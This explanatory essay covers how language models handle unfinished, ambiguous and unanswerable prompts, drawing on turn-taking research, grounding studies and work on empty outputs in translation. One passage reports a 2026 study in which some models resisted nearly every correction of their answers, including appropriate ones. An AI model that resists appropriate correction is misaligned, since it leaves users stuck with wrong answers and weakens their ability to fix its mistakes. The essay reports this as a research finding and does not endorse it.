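# Why language models answer incomplete prompts, and how they learn to decline

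## What are a model's options when a message arrives?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants run on such models. People often send these assistants messages that can't be properly answered as written, such as sentences cut off by accident, questions missing a necessary detail, and questions nobody can answer. A person who received one might wait for the rest, ask what the sender meant, admit to not knowing, or say nothing. An assistant nearly always replies, usually by attempting an answer. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often label a question ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly give direct answers in ordinary question answering.

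A message can be unfinished or ambiguous. The sender of "Can you remind me to call" hit send too early, leaving out whom to call and when. "Who played Annie?" is a complete question, but it has more than one possible answer. Aileen Quinn played the orphan in the 1982 film and Quvenzhané Wallis played her in the 2014 one, and the sender might instead be asking about *Annie Hall*, which starred Diane Keaton.

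### Tokens and the end token

Before a model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and each one has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes in the sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. After "Can you remind me to", the model would likely give "call" or "buy" a high probability and "purple" almost none.

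The surrounding software picks a token from the distribution. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 20% comes up about one time in five. Under plain sampling, any token with a non-zero probability can turn up, as explained in *Text generation strategies* by Hugging Face, a company that maintains a widely used software library for running language models. Greedy choice can get stuck repeating itself. In Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs*, a greedy model given the prompt "I am a cat." repeats that sentence over and over, while sampling adds that the cat lives indoors. With either method, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this for each new token.

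The software normally stops this loop when the model produces the end token, a special entry in the vocabulary that stands for no word. If the end token never comes up, the loop runs until it hits a length limit. Stopping is therefore a prediction like any other. At each step the model divides probability among the end token and every word in the vocabulary, and training determines where the end token gets enough to be chosen.

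### Base models, chat models and the template

Developers build an assistant in two stages. They first train a model on an enormous body of existing text to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Given "A list of colors: red, blue", the base model in Hugging Face's tutorial adds green, yellow, orange, purple and pink, then breaks off at a comma, as output can when it reaches a length limit. Developers then turn the base model into a chat model by training it further on conversations, so that its continuations read as an assistant's replies.

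After the second stage, the model still continues a sequence of tokens, as all models of this type do, whether or not they are chat-trained. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. The sequence is different for a chat model because a chat template adds fixed markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs drastically worse.

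The natural way to continue the words "Can you remind me to call" is to finish the sentence, perhaps with "my mother at six?". But the template puts an end-of-message marker straight after "call", so the model receives the message as finished even though the sentence is incomplete. The software then usually adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, though some models work without one. If a developer leaves this marker out of a template that needs it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

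### From the send button to the end token

Suppose a user sends the message "Can you remind me to call". The chat application adds it to the record of the conversation, together with any standing instructions from the developer. It wraps everything in the template, opens an assistant turn and calls the model. The model returns a distribution, and the software picks a token from it, say "Sure". A second pass produces a comma, and later passes produce the rest of "Sure, I'll remind you to call!" until the software picks the end token. The application then removes the markers and displays the text. The model computes nothing more until the application calls it again.

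The model has no part in deciding whether it is called, because pressing send triggers the call. The basic loop has no earlier step that could hold the message back or wait a few seconds for the rest of the sentence. A developer could put a separate program in front of the model to do that. Spoken systems already need something similar, because nobody presses send and software has to work out from the sound when the speaker has finished. It often gets this wrong. *Clarifying Completions* (Addlesee, Lemon and Eshghi, 2024) describes voice assistants that mistake a pause in mid-sentence for the end of a turn and interrupt to apologise for not understanding, so the user must start again. This affects people with dementia most, because they pause more often and for longer.

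Once the call has gone out, the first token settles whether the user gets any text. The end token is a candidate at the first position just as it is later on. If it comes up there, the assistant's turn contains nothing else: it is an empty turn. Any other token means that the reply has begun. Writing *x* for the whole conversation up to the start of the assistant's turn:

P(empty turn | *x*) = p(end token comes first | *x*)

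If the end-of-turn token had, for example, a probability of 0.001 at the start of a reply, sampling would produce an empty turn about once in a thousand calls. Greedy decoding would never produce one, because some other token is bound to have a higher probability. The first token tells us whether the turn is empty but much less about what sort of text follows. "Sorry" could begin a question or an apology for not being able to help, and it takes a few more tokens to tell which.

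Reasoning models write working notes, normally hidden from the user, before the visible reply. In the format that OpenAI documents for its open gpt-oss models, the output opens with a label that assigns the coming message to a channel. The model typically writes its analysis in one channel, closes that message, opens another in the channel meant for the user, and emits a stop token when the reply is complete. In such a model, the first token is a poor indicator of whether the user will get a reply. The model settles that after the analysis, which may by then include a remark that the user's sentence breaks off. The same format has another stop token for tool calls, where the model hands over to outside software such as a calendar. The screen may stay blank for a moment, but the software carries out the action and calls the model again with the result. A tool call therefore counts as an answer,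 even if it is a poor one, such as filing a reminder that reads only "call".

### What can come back

A model can respond to a message in four ways. It can answer as though the message contained everything it needed, ask a clarifying question to get the missing information, decline by telling the user that it won't answer, or produce an empty turn, which contains only the end token.

| Outcome | "Can you remind me to call" | "Who played Annie?" |
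|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Sure, I'll remind you to call!" | "Aileen Quinn played Annie." |
| Clarifying question | "Call who, and when?" | "Do you mean the 1982 film or the 2014 one?" |
| Declining in words | "I can't set this reminder, because the message doesn't include whom to call." | "I can't tell which production you mean, so I can't name the actress." |
| Empty turn | Nothing appears | Nothing appears |

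Addlesee and colleagues sort clarifying questions by how they attach to the incomplete sentence. If someone says "What is the zipcode of", a listener can repeat the last words and add a question word ("Zipcode of where?"), or guess the ending and ask for a yes or no. For the reminder, the guess might be "Your mother?". The listener can also ask a full question, such as "Whom would you like to call?", but this takes longer.

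Declining a request is a refusal if the model should not fulfil it, as with instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house, and an abstention if the model lacks the knowledge or information to answer. Nothing about Annie or the phone call is a reason to refuse, so both entries in the table are abstentions.

Published work divides these options differently, which matters when comparing results. Su and Cardie sort replies into direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions, with no category for an empty turn and no separate one for "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back when they should, uses "abstention" far more broadly. It gives credit for asking for clarification on an underspecified question, and on an ambiguous one it also gives credit for answering each reading in turn. By that standard, "Aileen Quinn in 1982, Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014"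 is an abstention, although the person who asked would see it as an answer, and probably the best one available. A high abstention score can therefore come from a model that asks, which means the user must send another message, from one that lists readings, which gives the user a little more to read, or from one that declines, which leaves the user without an answer.

The software around a model does not sort replies this way either. Every successful response from Claude carries a label for why generation stopped, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a natural end of turn as the most common. Ordinary answers get that label, and so do occasional empty responses. The "refusal" label comes from safety classifiers, programs that screen for prohibited material. A person or another model has to read the text to find out whether the model answered or asked.

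### What can be wrong with the message

An unfinished prompt breaks off before its request is complete. An underspecified prompt is complete but leaves out information needed to answer it well. Adding one word to the unfinished reminder makes it underspecified, because "Can you remind me to call Sam" is a complete sentence but doesn't give a time. An ambiguous prompt, such as the Annie question, has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. An unanswerable prompt can't be answered correctly from the information given or known. "What did Cleopatra dream on her last night?" is clear, but no clarifying question would make it answerable. For such prompts, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats recognising that one does not know as the appropriate response.

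Researchers disagree about what counts as underspecification. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) applies the word to any question that cannot be uniquely interpreted without more context. This includes questions with a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an unclear reference (the football or baseball Giants), an unclear perspective (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily) or an unstated standard (the "best" smartwatch). The Giants question is ambiguous in the narrower sense used here for Annie. That sense is worth keeping because one reply can comfortably cover two readings but not the capitals of every country.

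Questions of this broad kind are common even in the question sets that researchers use to test models. Huang and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on samples from four of these sets, and it marked between 15.9% (TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions) and 53.4% (FRAMES) of the questions as underspecified. The classifier matched expert-checked labels only 77% of the time, so the percentages are rough.

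Naik, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Detection and Resolution of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, give the difference between incomplete and ambiguous a formal definition. They imagine an oracle, an ideal answerer that knows everything up to the present and is always right. Someone puts a question to it once, and the number of answers classifies the question:

- no answer: the question is incomplete;
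- more than one answer: the question is ambiguous.

A question is normal if it has exactly one answer given the conversation so far. In one example, a child is 4 feet tall and a second child's height is the square root of that number. A machine replies that the second child's height is +2 or −2. The oracle returns only +2 because heights are positive, so the question is not ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" likewise has a single answer if the conversation has been about the 2014 film.

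This test classifies the reminder as incomplete and the Annie question as ambiguous, provided that the "everything" the oracle knows excludes the user's intentions. Otherwise, the oracle would know whom the user wanted to call and which film the user had in mind, and neither message would be defective. The definition also handles unanswerable questions awkwardly. "Who will win the 2040 World Cup?" counts as incomplete, although its wording lacks nothing, because an oracle whose knowledge stops at the present cannot answer it. The Cleopatra question counts as normal because the oracle knows what she dreamed. Naik and colleagues also assume that no question is both incomplete and ambiguous, but "Who played Annie in the" looks like both. When a question is incomplete, the oracle ends the exchange without answering, which is the formal counterpart of an empty turn.

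*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity in a way that allows for real models having less knowledge than an oracle. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The paper writes W(*x*) for the set of all correct answers to a question *x*, and calls the question ambiguous in the world when that set has more than one member. M(*x*) is the part of W(*x*) that a particular model can produce. A model that can produce only the answer for the 2014 *Annie* has one answer in M(*x*), so it has no basis for asking which film the user means. A model that can produce the answers for both films but names only one actress has chosen an interpretation for the user. When Tang and colleagues measured M(*x*) across models, larger models generally covered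 more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

They also define a clarification as a rewritten question rather than a question put to the user. The rewrite must have exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. "Who played Annie in the 2014 film?" meets both conditions, while "Who played Miss Hannigan in the 1982 film?" has one answer but to a different question. A user who replies "the 2014 one" to a clarifying question supplies the detail needed for such a rewrite. The reminder has no short list of possible readings, since the missing name could be anyone in the user's phone.

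## When do people stay silent, ask, or answer anyway?

Whether people wait for the rest of an incomplete message depends on how it reaches them. Someone who hears "Can you remind me to call" trail off from the next room probably waits. The same person, reading those words in a text message that a friend sent an hour ago, would more likely write back "Call who?". Staying silent is even harder after a complete question, because in conversation someone who is asked a question is obliged to speak.

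### How a question obliges someone to speak

The standard account of who speaks when comes from conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that works from detailed transcripts of recorded talk. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson set out to explain why one person usually talks at a time and why most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap. Listeners predict where the current unit of talk will end instead of waiting for silence. A unit can be as long as a sentence or as short as a word, and its end is a transition-relevance place, a point where a change of speaker becomes possible. A listener who hears "Can you remind me to call" expects at least a name to follow, so the speaker hasn't reached that point yet.

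At each transition-relevance place, three rules apply in order:

1. If the current speaker has picked out the next one, for instance by asking them a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else does.
2. If the current speaker has picked no one, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If no one starts, the current speaker may carry on, and the rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place.

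Only the first rule obliges anyone to talk. Questions trigger it because they are the first half of an adjacency pair, in which one kind of remark calls for a particular kind of reply. A greeting calls for a greeting, and an invitation calls for an acceptance or a refusal. In one of the transcripts, a boy complains that someone took his chair and immediately gets a denial.

The rules also affect how people interpret silence. Two people in another transcript chat on and off about shoes and sweaters, then say nothing for 14 seconds, and a little later for 90. Sacks and colleagues call this a lapse. It is unremarkable because neither person had just asked the other anything. After a question, a silence can't be a lapse, because it counts as a pause before the addressee's turn. The silence is therefore the addressee's, and the asker will look for a reason for it. The other person may not have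 heard, may be thinking, or may prefer not to say. A long pause after "Are you coming on Saturday?" sounds like a no even before the other person answers.

Most of the 1974 examples are in English. Researchers who later compared ten languages from around the world found the same tendency to avoid overlaps and silences, although the usual gap between speakers varied by language.

### Asking "who?"

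The person addressed can meet the obligation to speak without answering. In one of the transcripts, Anna asks Bea whether last night was the first time she had met "Missiz Kelly". After a second, Bea says "Met whom?" Anna repeats the name, and Bea answers yes. Conversation analysts call this repair. Bea's question identifies the word that caused the trouble and delays the answer by only two short turns. "Call who?" would work the same way as a reply to the reminder.

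Repair is one of the tools of grounding, the process by which people establish that they understand each other. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan argued that people look for only as much evidence of understanding as their purpose requires, and that the easiest way to get it depends on the medium. A puzzled look is enough to request clarification in person, but a question sent by letter may take a week to answer. People therefore guess at many small uncertainties instead of asking.

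Guessing is reasonable when the other person can correct a wrong guess, but correction is less dependable with language models. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how five models responded when their first answers were challenged in three ways. Some models resisted almost every correction, including appropriate ones, while others readily accepted inappropriate ones. When a model resists correction, a wrong guess can be worse for the user than a clarifying question would have been.

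Asking a needless question is also a mistake. *Pardon?* (2026) describes a test for models that take audio, in which testers mask part of a recording and then ask about its content. A model fails if it asks for clarification when the masked part doesn't affect the answer. When the answer does depend on that part, the model should notice the loss and try to get the missing information.

### When silence is normal

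People stay silent when the speaker hasn't finished. They can tell from the grammar, intonation, an intake of breath or a raised hand. On a phone, they can tell from the moving dots that show someone typing. They also stay silent when the speaker is addressing somebody else, which a name or a glance usually makes clear.

People may also stay silent when someone else could answer. In one of the 1974 transcripts, Jim asks whether any of the guys have read a certain story about Walter Mitty. Ken and Roger both reply, though neither was obliged to. When only two people are talking, a listener who lets an opening pass will eventually get the next turn, but in a larger group someone else may take it, and the listener may never have to speak.

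People also sometimes stay silent because speaking would do more harm than good, for example by interrupting a story, waking a baby or giving a lawyer a statement to use against them.

A one-to-one text chat with an assistant removes nearly all of these reasons. The model receives no breath, glance or typing dots, and the chat template marks even a broken-off message as finished. The model is the only possible addressee, and it can't interrupt the user, who has already pressed send. Under the rules of turn-taking, this is when a person is most obliged to respond.

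In writing, "Can you remind me to call" is still visibly unfinished, and a person who noticed could wait a minute to see whether a second message arrived. A model in a basic chat loop can't wait like this. In group chats, it is again unclear who should answer, and some developers train models to wait in them.

### Answering questions that have no answer

Pressure to respond can lead people to give an answer when they don't have one. In a survey experiment, political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans for their views on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. A sizeable minority offered an opinion, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

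Children do something similar. When the psychologists Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked young children questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?", most of the children answered. Amanda Waterman and colleagues later found that children often answered a nonsensical question if it called for a yes or no, but mostly indicated that they didn't know or didn't understand if it was open-ended.

People can have sensible reasons for these answers. Someone who hears about an unfamiliar law from a professional interviewer has good reason to believe that the law exists, and can guess from its name what it might do. A child who says "no" to a nonsensical question may be rejecting the whole idea. Still, the interviewer records an opinion or a fact, with no sign that it was based on a guess.

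The experiments show that people decline more readily when a question offers "no opinion" as an acceptable reply or doesn't supply a ready-made yes or no. This is evidence against the idea that people naturally decline when they have nothing to go on. Users who type questions into a chat window seldom make declining this easy for the assistant.

### How people and models compare

Two studies led by Omar Shaikh, a computer scientist at Stanford University, compare people and models directly. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 100 human conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the conversation up to that point and had it write its own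 version. GPT-4 then labelled both versions for clarifying questions, follow-up questions (which ask for more about something already understood) and bare acknowledgements such as "I see".

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain such an act, but clarifying questions were rare in both. The first three rows of the table come from this study, and the last from the later one.

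| Conversation | Clarifying questions from a person in the role | Clarifying questions from a model in the role |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% of messages | 0% |
| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| Appeals for donations | 0.28% | 0% |
| Help from an assistant | 2% | 2% |

Teachers asked for clarification most often, in about 4 of every 100 messages, so a model that never did would have matched their choice in about 96. Much of the overall gap between people and models came from the other two acts. For instance, supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.87% of their messages, compared with 10.78% for GPT-3.5.

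Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't necessarily make it ask them at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, its follow-ups in the support conversations rose to 42.32% of messages, well above the human rate. Its clarifying questions rose from none to 1.16%, but they matched the places where human supporters asked them slightly less often than chance would predict.

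GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its task was to imitate a therapist or teacher, whose work consists largely of asking questions. The later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), uses records of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat logs. It reports that models initiated clarification in 2% of turns, compared with 6% for humans.

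The humans in that comparison, though, are the users in the same chats, who have a different role from the models. Much of their clarifying comes after the model has produced something. The study's third collection, MultiWOZ, contains conversations in which one person played the assistant and another the user. The human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the models.

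That doesn't prove that models ask as well as people do, because the tasks differed between the collections, which Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge makes direct comparison difficult, and a model did the labelling with only reasonable accuracy. Other figures do suggest a difference. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models but in only 3% with the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The people playing assistant needed few questions to avoid these problems, perhaps because they guessed better, asked at better moments or had easier requests.

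In WildChat, misunderstandings also tended to continue. The chance that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after a turn that had signalled one.

The same study includes a benchmark called RIFTS, made of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. On messages labeled as needing a clarifying or follow-up question, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, asked one only 2.22% of the time. It is hard to conclude from this that models ask less often than people would, because the researchers labeled the messages using a model trained to predict how users would react, rather than human judgments. "I need to remove a heart" clearly needs a question, but the benchmark says the same of "What causes tailbone pain?", which most people who knew the common causes would surely just answer.

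### Voice agents that answer everyone in the room

The question of who is speaking to whom is easy to overlook in text chat but comes up again in spoken conversation. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, studied what happens when a machine treats all the speech it detects as addressed to it. They had video of 100 encounters between museum visitors and Pepper, a talking robot, from 2022, and of 11 conversations with ChatGPT's voice mode from 2025, all in French. They analysed one episode with the robot and two with ChatGPT in detail. Three episodes can show how treating all speech this way causes trouble, but not how often, and the researchers avoid generalising from them.

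In the museum, a visitor called Tom tries to say goodbye to the robot, but it keeps asking whether he has to leave. Between attempts, his companion Ana comments on it too quietly for its microphones to pick up. Tom's third farewell is "salut", which can mean "bye" or "hi" in French. The robot says hello and starts again. Tom and Ana walk out while it is still talking.

The ChatGPT of 2025 gave far better replies but had much the same trouble timing them. Rudaz and colleagues trace the behaviour of both machines to how they detect the end of a turn. Software listens for speech, and after a long enough silence it treats the turn as over and triggers a reply. OpenAI does not disclose how the voice mode works, so for ChatGPT this is an inference from the company's developer documentation and users' complaints. The silence timer serves the same purpose as the send button in text, but it only registers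 that sound has stopped and can't distinguish a question to the assistant from a remark to a friend. Systems that continuously predict when a speaker will finish already existed in 2025, but almost no commercial product used them.

The people in the videos worked around the timer. Three men playing cards had ChatGPT explain the rules to one of them, Cédric, through his phone. When Cédric asked how many cards each player should get, his friend Guillaume held up three fingers and mouthed "trois". ChatGPT recommended ten. Guillaume shook his head and held up three fingers again, still without speaking. Cédric then told ChatGPT that they preferred three, and it answered that three was perfect to start with.

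Emma, who has lost her central vision and had never used a voice agent, wanted ChatGPT to read a newspaper page aloud from her phone's camera. As it began, she said "oui" and "d'accord", the small acknowledgments listeners make to show that they are following and want the speaker to go on rather than to take a turn themselves. ChatGPT treated each one as a turn, broke off in the middle of a word or sentence, and started again. Only a whispered "oui" didn't interrupt it. After the fifth interruption, Emma twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue. She made no more acknowledgments in the remaining minutes of the conversation.

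## What does a model trained only to continue text do with an unfinished prompt?

A base model given the broken-off reminder finishes the sentence and continues with text that often follows such a line, perhaps a reply from someone else in the same invented conversation. After "Who played Annie?", it may name an actress or write another question. Both behaviours come from how developers train base models and what the training text contains.

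### The next-token loss

The chain rule of probability combines a model's next-token probabilities into a probability for a whole passage of *n* tokens:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If "my" has a probability of 0.3 after "Can you remind me to call", and "mother" then has a probability of 0.2, the continuation "my mother" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

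Training adjusts the model to make a number called the loss as small as possible:

loss = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

Suppose the word after "call" in the training text is "Sam". If the model gave "Sam" a probability of 0.02, that position adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms), compared with 1.6 for a probability of 0.2. Each training adjustment makes the word that came next a little more probable in similar contexts, and other words less probable. Over many texts, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If "my" comes next in 30% of such passages, the ideal probability for "my" is 30%.

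Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that no term in this objective refers to the world. A high probability means that a sentence is typical, not that it is correct. The objective also has no term for whether anyone wanted a continuation. Predicting the rest of a shopping list is scored the same way as predicting a doctor's answer to a patient. Almost every position in the training text has a next word to predict, so the model gets a lot of practice at choosing words and very little at stopping.

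### What the training text leaves out

The model's only practice at stopping comes from the ends of documents. Developers typically join their documents into one long stream, separated by a delimiter that serves as the base model's end token, then cut the stream into blocks of equal length, such as 4,096 tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the end token is the right prediction at about one position in a thousand, after a closing paragraph, a last comment or a page footer. The cuts between blocks fall at arbitrary points and have no end token, so a sentence broken off at the edge of a block doesn't teach the model to stop there.

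Silence leaves few traces in such a corpus. If a thousand people read a forum question and three reply, the corpus contains those three replies and nothing from the others, including those who didn't know the answer or couldn't tell what the question meant. When someone receives half a text message and waits for the rest, the only record of the wait is a gap between two timestamps, which is lost if the log includes only the words. Novels and transcripts do mention silences, but descriptions such as "She said nothing" teach a model to write about silence rather than stay silent.

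Unanswered posts are a partial exception. A page with a question and no replies has an end token soon after the question, so the model can learn that text sometimes stops there. But an end token also follows the last question of a quiz, or a question whose replies were lost because the software that collected the page saved only the first post. The probability of an end token after a question reflects all these cases, and few of them involve a person who chose not to answer.

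### Guessing the document

A base model receives the prompt without a chat template, so nothing marks it as a message from a user. It could be the start of many kinds of document, and the likely continuation depends on which. Writing *x* for the prompt, *y* for a continuation and *d* for a kind of document:

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ over *d* of p(*d* | *x*) × p(*y* | *x*, *d*)

The probability of a continuation is its average probability across the kinds of document, weighted by how likely each kind is given the prompt. The equation holds for any collection of text, because every passage comes from some document. It describes a base model to the extent that the model has learned the frequencies in its training text. It doesn't imply that the model contains a list of document types.

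Suppose "Who played Annie?" appears in only three kinds of document: a list of quiz questions, a forum thread and an article about the films. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Document | Weight | Another quiz question | Names an actress | Asks which version | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list | 50% | 90% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Forum thread | 30% | 5% | 40% | 15% | 40% |
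| Film article | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0% | 20% |
| **All three, weighted** | **100%** | **47.5%** | **31%** | **4.5%** | **17%** |

With these numbers, the most likely outcome is another question, such as "Who played Oliver?". That fits a quiz, though it would be useless as an assistant's reply. It also makes further questions more likely, because the text now looks more like a quiz. In the forum thread, "something else" occurs when the person who asked keeps writing ("It's been bugging me all day"). The forum thread is also the only source of a clarifying question.

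Adding "A:" to the end of the prompt gives each document a new weight, proportional to its old weight multiplied by the chance that "A:" would come next in that kind of document.

| Document | Old weight | Chance that "A:" comes next | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz list | 50% | 4% | 88% |
| Forum thread | 30% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Film article | 20% | 1% | 9% |

The quiz list now has most of the probability, even though it was the least likely to provide an answer. But "A:" also rules out quizzes that print only questions. If an actress's name follows "A:" 95% of the time in all three kinds of document, the chance of getting an answer rises from 31% to 95%. The model almost never asks a clarifying question, since people who ask "Which version?" on a forum rarely write "A:" first. A prompt format that gets a base model to answer can therefore also stop it from asking for clarification.

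Real base models do produce text that seems to belong to some other document. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) gave ordinary instructions to Meta's LLaMA-7B base model and searched for its most probable outputs. Some were fragments of LaTeX, a markup language that many scientists use to write papers. Others repeated the prompt. For example, when the prompt was a parent's message telling the children to keep the cats away from a new puppy, the most probable output was the same message.

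### Finishing the reminder

The kind of document matters much less for the prompt "Can you remind me to call". In a text-message log, a novel or a transcript, the next words are likely to be the person to call. The kind of document mainly affects whether that person is "my mother", "the plumber" or "Inspector Hale".

When the user leaves out a name, the model spreads probability over many possible names. Aboulalaâ contrasts positions where one token is far ahead, as after "The capital of France is", with positions where many tokens are about equally likely, as after "The story begins with". The reminder is of the second kind. The software picks one token either way, so a name that narrowly beat hundreds of others looks as certain on the screen as "Paris". A user who meant to write "Dr Patel" might get "my mother", which is a fine continuation because the loss rewards plausible names and only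 the user knows the right one.

Documents also very rarely end with the words "to call", so the end token should be even less likely here than after a complete question.

### Why the likeliest output can be nothing

Softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the end token always has some probability, however small. This leads to an odd result when researchers look for the mode, which is the model's most probable complete output.

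Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.0001 at the first position, and the most likely 50-token answer is made of tokens each with a probability of 0.8. By the chain rule, the whole answer has a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. The empty output needs only the end token, so its probability is 0.0001, about seven times higher. Unless some shorter answer is more likely, the empty output is the model's most likely output.

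Users would hardly ever see it, because sampling would produce it about once in 10,000 tries and greedy decoding never would. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to answers, but there are so many of them that each gets very little. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of ways to get text out of language models, compares this to flipping a slightly biased coin. If heads has a probability of 0.51, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, even though that sequence is very unlikely.

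In this example, where each token has a probability of 0.8, an answer is more probable than the empty output only if it has 41 tokens or fewer. "Aileen Quinn" would be far more probable than the empty output, but a recipe or a travel plan would be too long.

### Three studies of empty outputs

Researchers first measured this in machine translation, where a model produces a translation token by token using the same chain rule. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the mode with certainty. Checking every possible translation is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of 20 words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. But adding a token to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than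 the best complete one found so far.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the exact search on 2,169 English news sentences to be translated into German. The mode was the empty translation for 51.8% of them, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. Neither greedy choice nor beam search ever returned an empty translation. Beam search, the usual method in translation, keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step (ten in this case). It missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and its translations were much better as a result. They scored 30.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 2.1 for the exact search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems worked only because the search made the right number of mistakes. They attributed the problem to the model, which had not learned that a translation must convey the meaning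 of the original.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued against focusing on the mode, the single most probable translation, which MAP decoding searches for. They drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence from models for three language pairs, in both directions. Depending on the model and the text, between 2.8% and 33.3% of the sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples. For those sentences, an empty translation appeared only 1.2 times on average in the 1,000 samples. The samples as a whole resembled human translations reasonably well in length and choice of words.

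For many sentences, all 1,000 samples were different, so even the most probable translation had a tiny share of the probability. Eikema and Aziz therefore blamed the search for the most probable translation and suggested choosing the sample most similar, on average, to the others. An empty translation would score badly because it resembles none of them.

Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to much larger models, including LLaMA-7B. On 1,000 instructions from a public collection, LLaMA-7B's mode was empty 70.7% of the time. The geometric mean probability of an empty output was about 0.00011, close to the invented figure in the example above. For two versions of the model trained further on instructions, the mode was empty for only 16% and 7.7% of the instructions.

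Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact, such as the name of Google's email service. Open-ended prompts tended to have empty modes. This makes sense because their probability is divided among many long answers instead of being concentrated on one short answer.

### Model error or noisy data?

Yoshida and colleagues disagree with Stahlberg and Byrne about the cause. They argue that a perfect model would have the same problem if its training data contained even a little noise of a repetitive kind. Suppose a prompt has *N* equally good outputs, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of *M* bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/*N* and each bad one ε/*M*. A bad output is therefore the mode whenever

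ε > 1 / (1 + *N*/*M*)

For a short sentence with 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, more than a third of the data would have to be bad for the mode, the single most likely output, to be bad. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which could have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, a fraction of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough if there are again 10 bad ones. If one example in a trillion is bad, sampling will produce a bad abstract about once in a trillion tries, but the mode will be bad.

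Measurements from a Chinese-to-English translation model support the idea that the spread of probability across good outputs matters. As the source sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, but the empty translation was more often the single most probable output. The probability of any particular good translation must therefore have fallen faster.

Noise alone can't explain empty modes, because they also appear when the training data contains no empty outputs. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every pair with an empty side from their English-German training data. About half the translations from a beam search with 512 candidates were still empty. The paper traces this to two features of the training.

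One was label smoothing, a technique that holds the probability of the correct token below 100% to prevent overconfidence. It lowers a translation's probability a little at each token, so a long translation loses more than an empty one. In one example, the log-probability of a 20-word translation falls from −8.0 to −10.2, while that of the empty translation falls only from −8.94 to −9.41, which makes the empty translation the most probable. Even without label smoothing, more than 42% of the translations were empty.

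The more important feature was that every sentence ended with the same token, whatever its length. The model learned to make that token very probable after sentences of many lengths, and some of that probability carried over to length zero, which it had never seen. When Shi and colleagues used a separate end token for each sentence length, empty translations fell to between 2% and 2.5%. Making lengths more predictable also helped. Without label smoothing, keeping only the most common half of target lengths for each source length cut empty English-to-German translations from 42.5% to 1%.

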